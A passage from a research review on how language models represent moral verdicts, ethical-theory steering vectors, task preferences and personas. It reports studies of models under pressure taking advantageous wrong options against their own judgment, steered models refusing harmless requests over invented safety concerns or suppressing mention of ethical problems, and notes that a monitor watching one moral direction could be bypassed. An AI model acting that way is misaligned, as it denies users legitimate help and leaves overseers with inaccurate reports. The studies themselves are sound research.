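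The heads' role is also less certain when the answer is not an evaluative word. In one test, the researchers listed the two versions of a pair as options A and B and had the model complete "I choose Option". In a typical set of pairs, the models chose the better version about 90% of the time. Removing the ten heads reduced this preference by a median of 24% on moral pairs and 21% on pairs about other norms, compared with 5% and 7% for random heads. But the reduction was larger than for every random set of heads in only six of the 14 models on moral pairs and seven on other norms. In two instruction-tuned models, the preference grew. The circuit may therefore serve partly to put a verdict into words, and some models may not need it when they only have to pick an option.

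## Checking that a moral steering vector controls what it is named for

Liga and colleagues found that their ten attention heads were not specifically moral by also measuring verdicts about other norms. Many steering experiments lack such a comparison. A vector called "utilitarian" may make a model's answers more utilitarian through something all ethical vectors share, such as a push to discuss ethics of any kind.

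Utilitarianism judges an act by the welfare it produces, whereas Kantian deontology judges it by the rule it follows. They often recommend the same act for different reasons. A Kantian might refuse to deceive a friend because deception uses the friend merely as a means, while a utilitarian might refuse because the lie would do more harm than good. To build a vector that steers a model towards one theory, researchers often record the model's hidden states after an instruction to apply that theory, then subtract its hidden states after a neutral instruction. The resulting vector combines the effect of being told to apply any ethical theory with the effect of being told to apply that particular one.

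Comparing a moral steering vector with random vectors cannot show whether it controls the specific moral theory it is named for or something it shares with other ethical vectors. Suppose a Kantian vector raises a model's Kantian score by 0.20, a random vector raises it by 0.02, and a utilitarian vector raises it by 0.18. The Kantian vector beats the random one by 0.18 but the utilitarian one by only 0.02, so nearly all of its effect comes from something the two ethical vectors have in common.

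### Using the rival theory as a control

Xu and Sun base what they call the competing-target test on this comparison. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, they used 64 moral situations to build Kantian and utilitarian vectors for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B. They built the vectors with three methods, including using the weights of a probe and taking the average difference between hidden states. They then steered the models on eight new situations, and a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored every response for both theories. It gave no points for merely naming a theory, and 0 to 2 points each for using the theory's standard, applying it to the situation and supporting the conclusion with it. Dividing the total by six gives a score from 0 to 1.

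Let *K* be a response's Kantian score and *U* its utilitarian score, and let *k* and *u* be the two vectors. The average specificity of the pair is

½[(*K* under *k* − *K* under *u*) + (*U* under *u* − *U* under *k*)].

Averaging the two brackets corrects for one vector being stronger than the other. If *k* raised both scores by 0.2 and *u* raised both by 0.1, the first bracket would be 0.1, and *k* would look specifically Kantian. The second bracket would be −0.1, so the average would correctly be zero.

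Xu and Sun set a margin of 1/12 in advance, equal to half a point on the six-point scale. They classed a pair of vectors as failing only if the upper confidence bound on its specificity was below this margin. This criterion is stricter than failing to detect a difference, which could happen because there were too few situations. They also asked the models directly to apply one theory or the other. If this had not separated the scores, the scoring itself would have been at fault.

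A prompt for one theory raised that theory's score and lowered the other's, with a specificity between 0.74 and 0.98. With the steering vectors, specificity fell below the margin for every combination of recipe and strength in every model, and the highest upper bound was 0.05. Xu and Sun then repeated the test on 24 more situations, using the average-difference recipe at the highest strength. Over all 32 situations, the specificity was 0.021 in Llama, 0.012 in OLMo and 0.001 in Qwen.

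In one situation, a teacher suspects a student of cheating and can either follow the school's policy or falsify evidence. Without steering, OLMo chose to follow the policy and cited fairness and due process, and its response scored 0.83 for both theories. A prompt naming Kantian deontology changed the scores to 1.00 and 0.00. Steering with either vector left both scores at 0.83 and changed only a few words of the explanation.

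The two vectors produced word-for-word identical responses in 5% of pairs for Llama, 8% for OLMo and 33% for Qwen. On the first eight situations, nearly all of the identical responses in Llama and OLMo differed from the unsteered ones, so both vectors had changed the answer in the same way. Most of those in Qwen were the same as the unsteered response. This evidence does not depend on the scoring, which is useful because a second scoring model, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed only weakly with the first on Kantian scores (correlations of 0.22 to 0.34), although its scores led to the same classifications.

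### What the two vectors have in common

Each vector is the sum of a shared part *s* and a specific part *d*:

*k* = *s* + *d* and *u* = *s* − *d*.

When the vectors have equal length and cosine *c*, the specific part accounts for (1 − *c*)/2 of the squared length, by the calculation used earlier for the shared part of two directions. The cosines were 0.85 to 0.90, so the specific part accounted for 5 to 8% of the squared length, compared with 50% for unrelated vectors. At a cosine of 0.90, steering along *k* moves the hidden state more than four times as far along the shared part as along the specifically Kantian part.

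The shared part resembled the effect of an instruction to apply an unnamed ethical theory. It was less similar to the effect of adding a non-moral paragraph of the same length as the theories' definitions, so prompt length doesn't explain it. Vectors for virtue ethics and for two theories based on agreement between people also contained the shared part.

But the shared part is not purely moral either. When Xu and Sun asked for an economic or a legal perspective, the two resulting vectors also had a large part in common, and the cosine between that part and the ethical shared part was about 0.7. Much of what looks like a common moral component may therefore represent the request to answer from a stated perspective. This also makes it a poor candidate for a general measure of good and bad.

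### How far stronger steering helps

In Xu and Sun's main experiment, the strongest steering used vectors between a sixth and a half of their natural length, which is the length of the average change in the hidden state when the instruction changes. Because this steering was mild, they also tried longer vectors. They repeated the procedure with optimistic and pessimistic tones to check that it could work.

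| Average specificity | Llama | OLMo | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts defining an ethical theory | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Ethical vectors at twice their natural length | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Prompts naming a tone | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Tone vectors at twice their natural length | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

The tone vectors passed in all three models, and each moved responses towards its own tone. The ethical vectors passed only in OLMo. Both lowered the utilitarian score there, the Kantian one by more, and responses became less coherent or less accurate. The method can therefore produce a vector that controls what it is named for. But optimism and pessimism are opposites, so separating them is probably easier than separating two theories that often recommend the same act.

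One remedy is to steer along the specific part alone. In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) designed a method intended to do this for three chat models with 6 to 7 billion parameters. They borrowed a technique from the analysis of brain recordings to find directions along which hidden states vary much more under one moral theory than under the other. The user can then request a mixture, such as 70% utilitarian and 30% deontological.

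Yuan and colleagues mainly measure the effect by counting how often responses name each theory, or by comparing the probabilities of the two names after the words "From a". They also chose which neurons to intervene on by how closely each neuron's weights matched the output direction for a theory's name. The method could therefore make a model mention utilitarianism more often without changing how it reasons, although they report that human evaluation supported their results.

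When Xu and Sun steered with the difference vector between utilitarianism and Kantianism at its natural length, they produced about a tenth of the separation that prompting did. A random vector did equally well, because steering at that length in any direction lowered the utilitarian score more than the Kantian one. Longer difference vectors produced between a quarter and four-tenths of the separation before the responses deteriorated too much, compared with at most an eighth for random vectors. At eight times the natural length, OLMo stopped finishing its answers.

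In another experiment, they replaced the hidden states of the prompt's last token, at every layer, with those from a prompt that defined the theory. The model then assigned the same probabilities to its first word as it would have with that prompt, but the rest of the response showed almost none of the prompt's effect. A model can keep attending to an instruction's words as it writes, but replacing the last token's hidden states doesn't add those words to the prompt. The vectors' failure therefore doesn't show that models lack separate representations of the two theories. Prompting shows that models can tell them apart, so the distinction must exist somewhere, perhaps spread over many tokens.

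### Separate directions for framing and verdict

Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, seems to find the separation that Xu and Sun did not. Shi asked whether everyday acts were acceptable, using two framings. One began "Given the social rule that" and stated a norm, while the other began "Considering the outcomes and effects on those involved". The 720 training questions were divided equally between the two framings and, within each, between acceptable and unacceptable acts.

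Shi trained one probe to tell the framings apart and another to tell acceptable acts from unacceptable ones, then correlated positions along each probe's direction with both labels.

| Correlation | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing direction with framing | 0.899 | 0.875 | 0.978 |
| Framing direction with acceptability | 0.025 | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| Verdict direction with acceptability | 0.856 | 0.888 | 0.909 |
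| Framing direction with verdict direction | 0.030 | −0.032 | −0.021 |

Shi calls this a double dissociation because each direction tracks one property and barely tracks the other. Shi also calls the directions orthogonal, but the figures are correlations between positions along them, which can differ greatly from the cosine between the directions. The design would also be expected to produce low correlations, because framing and acceptability are independent in the training set, so tracking one does not help a probe predict the other.

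The framing direction may largely reflect wording. On 32 questions with new phrasing, the framing probe was right 59% of the time, compared with 75% for a simple keyword search. The direction also didn't predict whether a model would reason from rules or consequences when the question favoured neither.

Steering along the framing direction changed verdicts more than twice as much as steering along two random vectors. The details are hard to interpret because the paper reports opposite signs for one of the main effects. For rule-framed questions about acceptable acts, steering at layer 10 of Qwen raises the log odds of an "acceptable" answer by 2.03 in one table and lowers them by 1.08 in another, apparently at the same steering strength.

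Shi also wrote ten pairs of questions in which the two framings call for opposite answers. In one, a doctor has a single dose of a drug and must choose between a child and a 70-year-old who joined the waiting list first. Steering raised accuracy on the rule-framed questions from four out of ten to seven, and left it at eight out of ten on the others. Shi argues that a general push towards "acceptable" would have changed answers in both groups. But Shi also suggests that the model was too confident about the second group for any push to change its answers, in which case a general push could explain the result. Ten questions per group are too few to tell which explanation is right.

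Xu and Sun object that Shi attributes the effect to the framing without testing a competing framing. A suitable control would be a direction built in the same way for another framing, such as asking whether a decent person would do the act. If that direction changed verdicts just as much, the effect would not be specific to rules and consequences.

Shi compared the two framings directly, which partly answers this objection. The effect of a general request to apply some theory should mostly cancel out, as it does when Xu and Sun subtract one ethical vector from the other. The objection to Shi's outcome measure is harder to answer, because Shi measured whether the model called an act acceptable, which doesn't show whether it reasoned from a rule. Shi accepts part of this, and claims only that models are sensitive to how someone poses a moral question, not that they adopt a moral theory.

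The two results also conflict less than they appear to. Shi's framing direction is close to a topic direction, since it encodes what kind of question the model has received. The other result concerns a single verdict direction that separated acceptable from unacceptable acts under both framings, as would be expected if rule-based and consequence-based judgments share a representation of the verdict.

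### When a framing takes sides

Framing and verdict may be separate in Shi's data only because neither framing favoured a particular answer. Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Decoded but Unused*, retold 100 dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones* in sympathetic and condemning versions, then asked models whether the actions were justified. In the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-4B, the sympathetic version raised the log odds of "Yes" over "No" by an average of 12.18. In the base model the shift was 0.04, although a probe distinguished the versions with 92% accuracy.

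In the tuned model, the direction from condemning to sympathetic framing had a cosine of 0.31 with the output direction from "No" to "Yes" at the layer where the two were closest. The cosine at the same layer in the base model was 0.04. Konrad and colleagues conclude that both models represent the framing but only the tuned one uses it to judge. The base model may also have been less likely to answer yes or no at all, which would hide any influence of the framing on its answers.

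In the tuned model, the same direction also aligned with eight other pairs of evaluative words, including "correct" and "incorrect", but hardly at all with neutral pairs such as "cat" and "dog". Flattering and unflattering descriptions of food, music and weather did not produce this alignment at the same layer, even when followed by the moral question, but they did produce a weaker alignment nearer the output. This suggests that moral and non-moral content take partly separate routes to the same evaluative words. However, the moral texts were stories that argued for or against someone, so they differed from the non-moral texts in more than subject.

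### Distinct directions that can replace one another

Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, tested whether probes trained on one moral theory work on others, using five parts of the ETHICS benchmark and six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on deontology was 67% accurate on virtue, while one trained on common-sense morality was 51% accurate on justice, about chance. They take the uneven results as evidence against a single moral axis.

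But the five parts require different kinds of answer. The virtue questions ask whether a behaviour shows a particular trait, so the right answer can be "yes" for a vice. The utilitarian questions ask which of two situations, listed in random order, is preferable. A probe that had found a perfect good-or-bad axis would do badly on both. The failure to transfer between common sense and justice is more informative, because both parts require something like a judgment of approval.

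Later checks by Xu and colleagues weaken even that result. When they rephrased the scenarios, the probes' predictions correlated only weakly with those for the original scenarios, so the probes had partly learned the benchmark's wording. Steering along the probes' directions changed whether a model preferred option A or option B, but did not make its ethical answers more accurate. Models answered less consistently when the deontological and utilitarian probes confidently disagreed (correlations of 0.29 to 0.36), but difficult scenarios could cause both the inconsistency and the disagreement.

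*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?*, a 2026 workshop study of 13 open-weight models and six moral systems, reports that each system has its own direction, but that all of these directions lie in one "endorsement subspace", a small set of dimensions that influences the model's moral judgments. One system's direction can also largely replace another's in steering.

Different directions can have the same effect if the output depends on their combined contribution. For example, if the subspace consists of two of a hidden state's numbers and the verdict equals their sum, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but adding either one raises the verdict by 1. A safeguard that monitored only the first number would miss an attack that changed the second. The study identifies this weakness in defences built around a single moral direction.

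The study found the subspace in base models too. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example responses, reshaped the subspace more than later preference training. Xu and Sun describe a very similar workshop study of eleven models by Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan. The two studies may be versions of the same work, so they should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

### Moral theories compared with one another

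The endorsement subspace and Shi's single verdict direction both suggest that a model represents approval in a general way, whichever moral theory it is applying. Both are consistent with the shared verdict direction that Liga and colleagues found across moral and other norms. The shared part of Xu and Sun's vectors is weaker support, because it seems to represent a request for a perspective rather than approval.

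These findings do not establish that moral judgment and preference share components. Kantian and utilitarian judgments are both moral, so a model with a fully separate moral system could still use one endorsement component for both. Xu and Sun's economic and legal perspectives extend beyond ethics, but they concern how to reason about a decision, not what the model would choose for itself.

The competing-target test could address the question directly. A researcher could use the same method to build one vector for judging an act wrong and another for being unwilling to do a task, then score every response for both condemnation and refusal. If the two vectors changed both scores alike, a shared component would account for most of their effect. If each mainly changed its own score, as the tone vectors did, the model would have at least partly separate controls for condemning an act and declining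 to do it.

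## Comparing what a model judges wrong with what it prefers and does

Researchers have mostly studied what a model judges wrong separately from what it is unwilling to do. Gilg and colleagues' study of task choices is the most detailed work on what a model is willing to do. In one of its tests, a model's preferences reverse while the harm the tasks would do stays the same, so the test is well suited to looking for a difference between what the model prefers and what it judges wrong.

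### From choices to utilities

Gilg and colleagues' method of estimating each task's utility, μ, from many pairwise choices comes from *Utility Engineering*, a 2025 paper by Mazeika and colleagues. An earlier report from the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, gives the formula that links utilities to choices:

P(the model chooses A over B) = Φ(μ(A) − μ(B)).

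Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two tasks with equal utilities each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A utility difference of 1 gives the higher-utility task an 84% chance, and a difference of 2 gives it 98%.

Suppose a model chooses 100 times between each pair of three tasks: a maths problem, a short story and a data table.

| Pair | Times the model chose the first task | Times predicted by the fitted utilities |
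|---|---|---|
| Maths or story | 84 | 79 |
| Story or table | 84 | 79 |
| Maths or table | 90 | 94 |

Fitting only the first two rows would put neighbouring tasks one unit apart, which predicts that the model would choose maths over the table 98 times. It chose maths only 90 times, so no set of utilities fits all three rows exactly. Maximum likelihood selects the utilities that make the observed choices most probable, which are about 0.79 for the maths problem, 0 for the story and −0.79 for the table. Only the differences matter, so the zero point is arbitrary.

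Thousands of tasks form too many pairs to compare them all, so the earlier report used an algorithm that favoured pairs with similar estimated utilities and few previous comparisons. About 15 comparisons per task were enough. Three repeat runs produced utilities that correlated at 0.94 with the first set.

A model could make choices that fit these utilities without storing them, just as Friedman's billiards player makes good shots without knowing geometry. Finding out whether a model stores them requires looking at its hidden states.

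### A direction that predicts choices and can change them

Gilg and colleagues fitted utilities to 6,000 tasks, including real requests from ChatGPT users, competition maths problems and harmful requests. They showed the model each task by itself and recorded the hidden state at the token that ends the user's message. They trained a linear probe on 4,000 of the tasks to predict the utilities from these hidden states. The probe's weights are the preference vector.

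On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.867 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.943 in Qwen-3.5-122B. When the researchers left a topic out of training and tested the probe on it, the correlations were 0.834 and 0.872. A probe trained on the output of a separate text encoder did worse in both models, and the gap was larger on topics left out of training. A task's topic therefore explains some but not all of the probe's success.

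The probe's readings also followed changes in preference. After an instruction such as "you adore cheese", changes in the readings for cheese-related tasks correlated at about 0.95 with changes in the model's choices. In a finer test, the researchers gave the model a ten-sentence biography and changed only the sentence about the character's interests. In 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma, changing the character from disliking a subject to loving it raised the reading for the task on that subject more than for any of the other 49 tasks.

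Steering with the vector can control which of two tasks Gemma chooses. The researchers added the vector to the hidden states of one task's tokens and subtracted it from the other's. Across the reported range of steering strengths, the probability of choosing the steered task went from about 1% to about 99%. The effect was about as large when one task was harmful and the other benign, and a random direction had no effect. The researchers chose where that range ends after seeing the results, so the exact percentages are exploratory.

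Steering hardly worked in Qwen. A pilot with ten pairs of tasks produced a swing of 0.06 in the probability of choosing a task, about a fifteenth of Gemma's, although the probe predicted utilities at least as well in Qwen as in Gemma. Even Gemma's choices don't seem to depend on the vector. When the researchers removed it from every token, Gemma made the same choice in 98 to 99% of pairs, and removing random directions changed more choices than that. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the computation behind a choice is spread over many directions. The preference vector therefore works well for steering Gemma, but it is probably not the only place where Gemma represents its preferences.

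The vector also separated true statements from false ones, although the researchers had trained it only on task choices. The average readings for 500 true and 500 false statements were 1.9 standard deviations apart in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen. This separation resembles the link between goodness and truth that Lu and colleagues report for the Valence-Assent Axis, but in Gemma it depended on the role the model was given. When the researchers told Gemma in the prompt that it was a compulsive liar, the gap changed from 1.9 to −1.84, so false statements now had the higher readings. The role changed which statements the model was inclined to assert without changing which were true.

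### Reversing a model's preferences with an evil persona

A persona is a character that a model plays. By default, chatbots play a helpful assistant. Gilg and colleagues took 500 harmful requests, paired each with a harmless one on the same topic, and supplied a reply that carried out each request. They read the probe at the end of each reply. With the default assistant, the readings were on average 4.52 lower for harmful requests than for their harmless partners.

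The researchers then told the model that it was Damien Kross, a character who takes pleasure in suffering and finds constructive tasks disgusting. Under this persona, the readings for harmful tasks were 1.15 higher than those for harmless ones. The difference in the text encoder's readings moved in the same direction, from −3.23 to −1.01, but did not reverse. Another persona, an AI called Aura that believes it has experiences, weakened the original difference without reversing it, so adopting a persona is not enough to cause the reversal.

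| Harmful minus harmless | Default assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Preference vector in Gemma-3-27B | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Probe on the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The vector's readings followed what the active persona favours. If the vector measured how right or wrong a task is by ordinary standards, its readings should not have reversed when the persona changed, because helping someone plan a fraud does the same damage whichever persona provides the help.

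Other tests support the same conclusion. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the default assistant's, but the probe trained on the assistant predicted the evil persona's utilities with a weak positive correlation of 0.243. When the researchers steered the model in the positive direction during open-ended conversation, the evil persona's average evilness score rose from 3.14 to 4.9, while the default assistant's stayed at the bottom of the scale. If the direction represented cruelty or kindness, steering would have moved both personas towards the same conduct.

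Two facts suggest that the vector tracks more than obedience to the persona prompt. Gilg and colleagues trained the probe without any persona prompt, and they could steer the evil persona to choose helpful tasks against its instructions.

The reversal occurred only in Gemma, and only at the end of the supplied reply. The evil persona shrank the difference between harmful and harmless tasks but did not reverse it at the end of the user's message in both models, or at the end of the reply in Qwen. Personas trained into a model's weights may also work differently from prompted ones. After the researchers fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist, the assistant's probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's preferences, and the sadist's probe had a correlation of 0.05 with the assistant's preferences.

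### The missing moral reading

The reversal shows that the preference vector doesn't represent a fixed standard of right and wrong, but the model's moral verdicts might have reversed along with its preferences. A model playing a villain could represent cruelty as wrong but attractive, or as right. The prompt favours the first possibility, since it includes the line "You have no redeeming qualities and you know it." Kross understands the moral verdict and enjoys defying it. The prompt doesn't show whether the model's hidden states preserve that distinction.

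Testing whether the model represents wrongness separately from preference would take a second probe. A researcher could train it on right and wrong acts under the default persona, then compare its readings with those of the preference vector while the model plays Kross. If harmful tasks still had low readings on the moral probe but high ones on the preference vector, the model would be representing wrongness separately from what it favours. If both readings reversed, the result would be harder to interpret, because the probe and the vector could reflect one shared evaluation, or the persona could have changed two separate evaluations at once. Only steering or ablation could distinguish these possibilities.

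No published study appears to have made this comparison, but existing probes and models could be used to make it. Shi's direction for acceptable and unacceptable acts could serve as the moral probe, and Shi found it in three models, including Llama-3.1-8B. Gilg and colleagues tested their own probe on versions of the same model with characters trained into the weights. One of these characters gives malicious advice that looks helpful, and its preferences were slightly opposite to the ordinary model's. Measuring Shi's direction in that version would be a small experiment, though researchers would first have to check that the direction is reliable on descriptions of tasks, which differ from the everyday acts in Shi's questions.

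Research on truth offers a partial parallel. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play ten historical figures and five generic characters from past eras. They applied truth probes to claims now known to be false that the character would have believed, such as the view in Darwin's time that an invisible aether carries light. Fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on answers in character made it play the part convincingly, but raised the probe readings for these claims by only 0.05, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Prompting also changed what the model said but had little effect on the readings. Still, the readings were higher for the character's false beliefs than for other false claims on the same topics, so the persona had some effect.

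This result and the compulsive liar experiment together suggest that a model can keep track of what is true while preferring to say something else. The inference is tentative because the two experiments used different models and because a liar differs from someone who is sincerely mistaken. A model's moral judgments could likewise stay the same when its preferences change.

Sturgeon and colleagues also found a much larger change in the readings when they tested models with emergent misalignment, the spread of harmful behaviour from narrow training. In Llama, the readings rose by 0.28 for false claims about historical evil, including claims that denied atrocities and claims that endorsed the people responsible. An endorsement is close to a moral verdict, so training that changes a model's character this deeply may also change its moral representations, though a truth probe measures these only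 indirectly.

Models' answers to moral questions do shift with the persona. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, gave 15 models a moral foundations questionnaire while the models played different characters, and measured how much the answers varied between characters. The most susceptible model's answers varied only 1.6 times as much as the least susceptible model's. Since a model playing Darwin can deny modern science without much change in its truth readings, we can't tell from these answers whether the models' internal moral judgments changed.

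### Acting against a stated judgment

A model's behaviour can also show a preference that differs from its moral judgment, even without a persona. The hospital worker Dana, who is tempted to enter a false waiting time, comes from a set of 248 scenarios in Reblitz-Richardson's *Principled Under Pressure*. Each scenario puts pressure on a norm. The pressure might be a reward for faking success, a user who pushes back, a forbidden shortcut, loyalty to one's own group, or a task that can succeed only by harming a third party. For each scenario, Reblitz-Richardson used separate prompts to ask the model for its judgment and for its own choice.

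A difference between the two answers could come from the change in wording, so every scenario had a second version in which mundane details replaced the pressure. Another control used a system prompt that told the model to take the wrong option, to check that the test could detect a large gap.

The first results cover 136 scenarios that Reblitz-Richardson selected because OLMo-3-7B-Instruct had taken the wrong option in at least some runs. The model usually acted against its own judgment in 19% of these scenarios, compared with 10% of the matched versions without the pressure and 58% when the system prompt ordered the violation. Where both versions could be scored, the pressure raised this share by 10 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0 to 19. Because of how the scenarios were selected, the 19% does not estimate how often the model acts against its judgment in general.

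A more sensitive measure uses the probability that the model gives to the wrong option.

| Average probability of the wrong option | When acting | When judging | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With pressure | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Pressure removed | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

The pressure adds 0.054 (0.021 to 0.086), which is the difference between the two differences before rounding. This increase was larger, at 0.079, in the 67 scenarios where the model gave the same judgment under four different wordings, so unstable judgments don't explain the gap.

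Most of the difference between the model's actions and its judgments existed even without pressure. One reason is that the model reasoned before it judged but had to act at once. The table also shows that pressure affected judgment as well as action, raising the probability of the wrong option by 0.10 when the model judged and by 0.16 when it acted. Either one shared evaluation with different inputs or two separate evaluations could produce this pattern. The experiment can't decide between them because Reblitz-Richardson measured only behaviour and did not intervene on the model's hidden states.

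### How later training and reasoning change the gap

Reblitz-Richardson then compared five models on 586 scenarios, including variants of the original ones. This time the models had to answer with a single letter both when judging and when acting, which removed the difference in reasoning time.

| Model | What the pressure added to the gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.028 | 0.020 to 0.036 |
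| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.018 | 0.008 to 0.029 |
| Tulu 3 | 0.001 | −0.007 to 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, without reasoning | −0.001 | −0.011 to 0.008 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −0.008 | −0.023 to 0.009 |

The comparison between Llama and Tulu 3 is the most useful because Meta and the Allen Institute for AI trained them from the same base model. Only Llama showed the gap, so whether a model acts on its judgment depends at least partly on its post-training. The two developers' methods differ in too many ways to identify the cause, although Tulu 3 showed no gap even after the first stage of its post-training.

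Preference optimization itself made both OLMo-3 and Tulu 3 lean slightly further towards the advantageous but wrong option when acting than when judging, even with nothing at stake. The increases were 0.011 and 0.017.

Asking a model to reason about what was at stake before acting brought its choices closer to its judgments. Compared with restating the situation at similar length, this reasoning reduced the probability of the wrong option by 0.35 in Llama and by 0.08 in OLMo, whose reasoning usually reached the length limit. Reasoning also reduced wrong choices when there was no pressure, so its effect isn't limited to countering temptation.

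In nearly all these scenarios, the option that followed the rule was also the less harmful one. Reblitz-Richardson also tested models on 264 other scenarios, in which waiting for a required approval would harm someone who was absent and openly breaking the rule would prevent that harm. After reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B switched directly between following and breaking the rule in 44 of them, and in 42 of those it switched to following it. OLMo also moved towards following the rule. Llama moved mostly towards contacting the person who could approve the exception, which would come too late to prevent the harm. A choice that is closer to a model's moral judgment may therefore often be one that is closer to the stated rule.

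### Refusal and moral judgment

Refusal seems to rely on machinery partly separate from moral judgment, even though refusing a request looks like acting on such a judgment. Gilg and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, whose title states its finding. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared refusal with moral judgment directly and found that, at the point where a model commits to a reply, the directions for refusal and disapproval were nearly unrelated in OLMo and Llama, and less clearly so in Qwen.

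In OLMo, refusal depended mainly on a narrow signal of harm, while moral judgment drew on much more of the model's moral information. In Llama, however, refusal drew on broader moral content. Even so, a model's refusals are poor evidence of what it judges wrong, because it can recognise a betrayal or an injustice that does not trigger a refusal.

The preference vector also differs from refusal, since strong steering in either direction could make Gemma refuse requests. Under negative steering, it refused harmless requests, citing invented safety concerns. Under positive steering, it sometimes refused work as beneath it.

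One experiment by Gilg and colleagues connects preference with moral evaluation. They gave Gemma long business documents, some of which contained an ethical problem that the model would normally point out, and steered it along a direction trained on task choices. Positive steering on the passage with the problem made the model less likely to mention it, and negative steering on the matching passage in a harmless document made the model report problems that weren't there. Steering on an unrelated passage had no such effect. A direction trained on task choices can therefore change what the model identifies as unethical, or at least what it reports. Measuring a moral-verdict probe during the same steering would show whether the model's moral judgment changes or only its report.

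### What instruction tuning adds

Base models already contain much of the information behind both preference and moral judgment. In the earlier report from Gilg's project, a probe on the base version of Gemma-3-27B predicted the instruction-tuned version's preferences with a correlation of 0.63, though its accuracy fell more on unfamiliar topics than that of the tuned model's probe. The tuned model's advantage was greatest for maths, coding, and harmful or other sensitive requests, all of which developers concentrate on in later training.

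Reblitz-Richardson tracked a small set of directions for moral content through OLMo-3's training. The directions had almost stopped changing by the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated them by about 40 degrees, and later stages did not move them further. Because these directions separate moral from neutral text, they show when the model learns to recognize moral content, but not when it learns to judge what is right or wrong.

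*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* is better evidence about verdicts. It describes a method that searches for a set of moral labels that are coherent according to a base model, without using human labels. On two benchmarks of moral judgment, these labels were more accurate than the answers of the base models and chatbots used for comparison. Base models can evidently produce moral verdicts that ordinary questions don't elicit.

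That fits the conclusion of *Decoded but Unused* that both the base and tuned versions of Gemma-3-4B represent moral framing, but only the tuned version uses it to judge. Konrad and colleagues traced the resulting shift in the tuned model's verdicts to a few attention heads. Replacing the output of ten heads with its average reduced the shift in log odds from 12.18 to 5.04, while doing the same to ten random heads left it at about 12.4. All ten instruction-tuned models they tested showed the shift, which ranged from 3.6 in Llama-3.1-8B to about 17.8 in Qwen2.5-32B. They compared only one of these models with its base version.

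In 17 of the 100 dilemmas, the tuned Gemma was no more favourable after the sympathetic version than after the condemning one. Fifteen of those were told in the first person by someone responsible for the wrongdoing, such as an abusive parent or a war criminal. The model's response evidently still depended partly on the act itself, whatever the narrator said in its defence.

Liga and colleagues' results limit the claim that base models leave moral information unused. Their base models judged comforting a child more favorably than mocking one when they only had to complete a sentence. On their original moral pairs, instruction tuning changed the total size of the attention heads' effects, with changes ranging from a 48% reduction in Llama-3.2-1B to a 20% increase in Qwen2.5-14B, but it had little effect on how the total was divided among the heads. Base models can therefore turn moral content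 into a verdict when given a suitable prompt. In Gemma, tuning may have added only a tendency to answer direct questions and to let a sympathetic or hostile account influence the answer.

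## Editing a model's values under each answer

Suppose a developer wants a language model to take cruelty to animals more seriously without changing anything else. The change will spread furthest if every verdict lies on one axis. The model may then judge rude guests and clumsy prose more harshly too. If truth and task choice also use that axis, it may reject true statements about dog fighting or refuse to write a history of it. A shared axis can also help, because one correction may spread to cases the developer never thought of. For example, teaching the model to take carelessness about evidence more seriously might make it take carelessness about safety more seriously too.

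If a model represents moral judgment separately from its other preferences, a developer can edit the first without changing the second. But the developer then has to correct each domain in turn, and editing the model's moral judgments may not change what it does. The model could condemn dog fighting when asked and still help advertise a fight, because its choice of tasks depends on something other than its moral judgments.

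Under the third possibility, a shared route plus information about the standard at stake, the developer would push the shared verdict towards "bad" only when the text concerns the treatment of animals.

### Calculating the spillover

Let *m* be the moral verdict direction and *g* the general one, both of length one, with cosine *c*. Adding *m* to a hidden state moves it by *m* · *g* = *c* along *g*. To avoid this, the developer can subtract the overlap and steer along what is left,

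*r* = *m* − *cg*, which has length √(1 − *c*²).

Liga and colleagues measured cosines of 0.72 to 0.94 between the directions for moral verdicts and for verdicts about other norms. If the direction for other norms can substitute for the direction for general value, these cosines give a rough forecast of the effects of an edit.

| Cosine | Movement along *g* from a unit step along *m* | Length of *r* | Step along *r* that moves the moral reading by 1 |
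|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 2.9 |
| 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 1.4 |

In the first model, almost all of the edit falls along *g*. Steering along *r* avoids this, but the step has to be nearly three times as long, and long steps tend to make a model's text incoherent. Some of the difference between *m* and *g* is sampling error, and the subtraction that produces *r* keeps all of that error while removing most of the signal. Steering along *r* will also barely change the model's answer if that answer depends mainly on *g*, because the edit leaves *g* unchanged.

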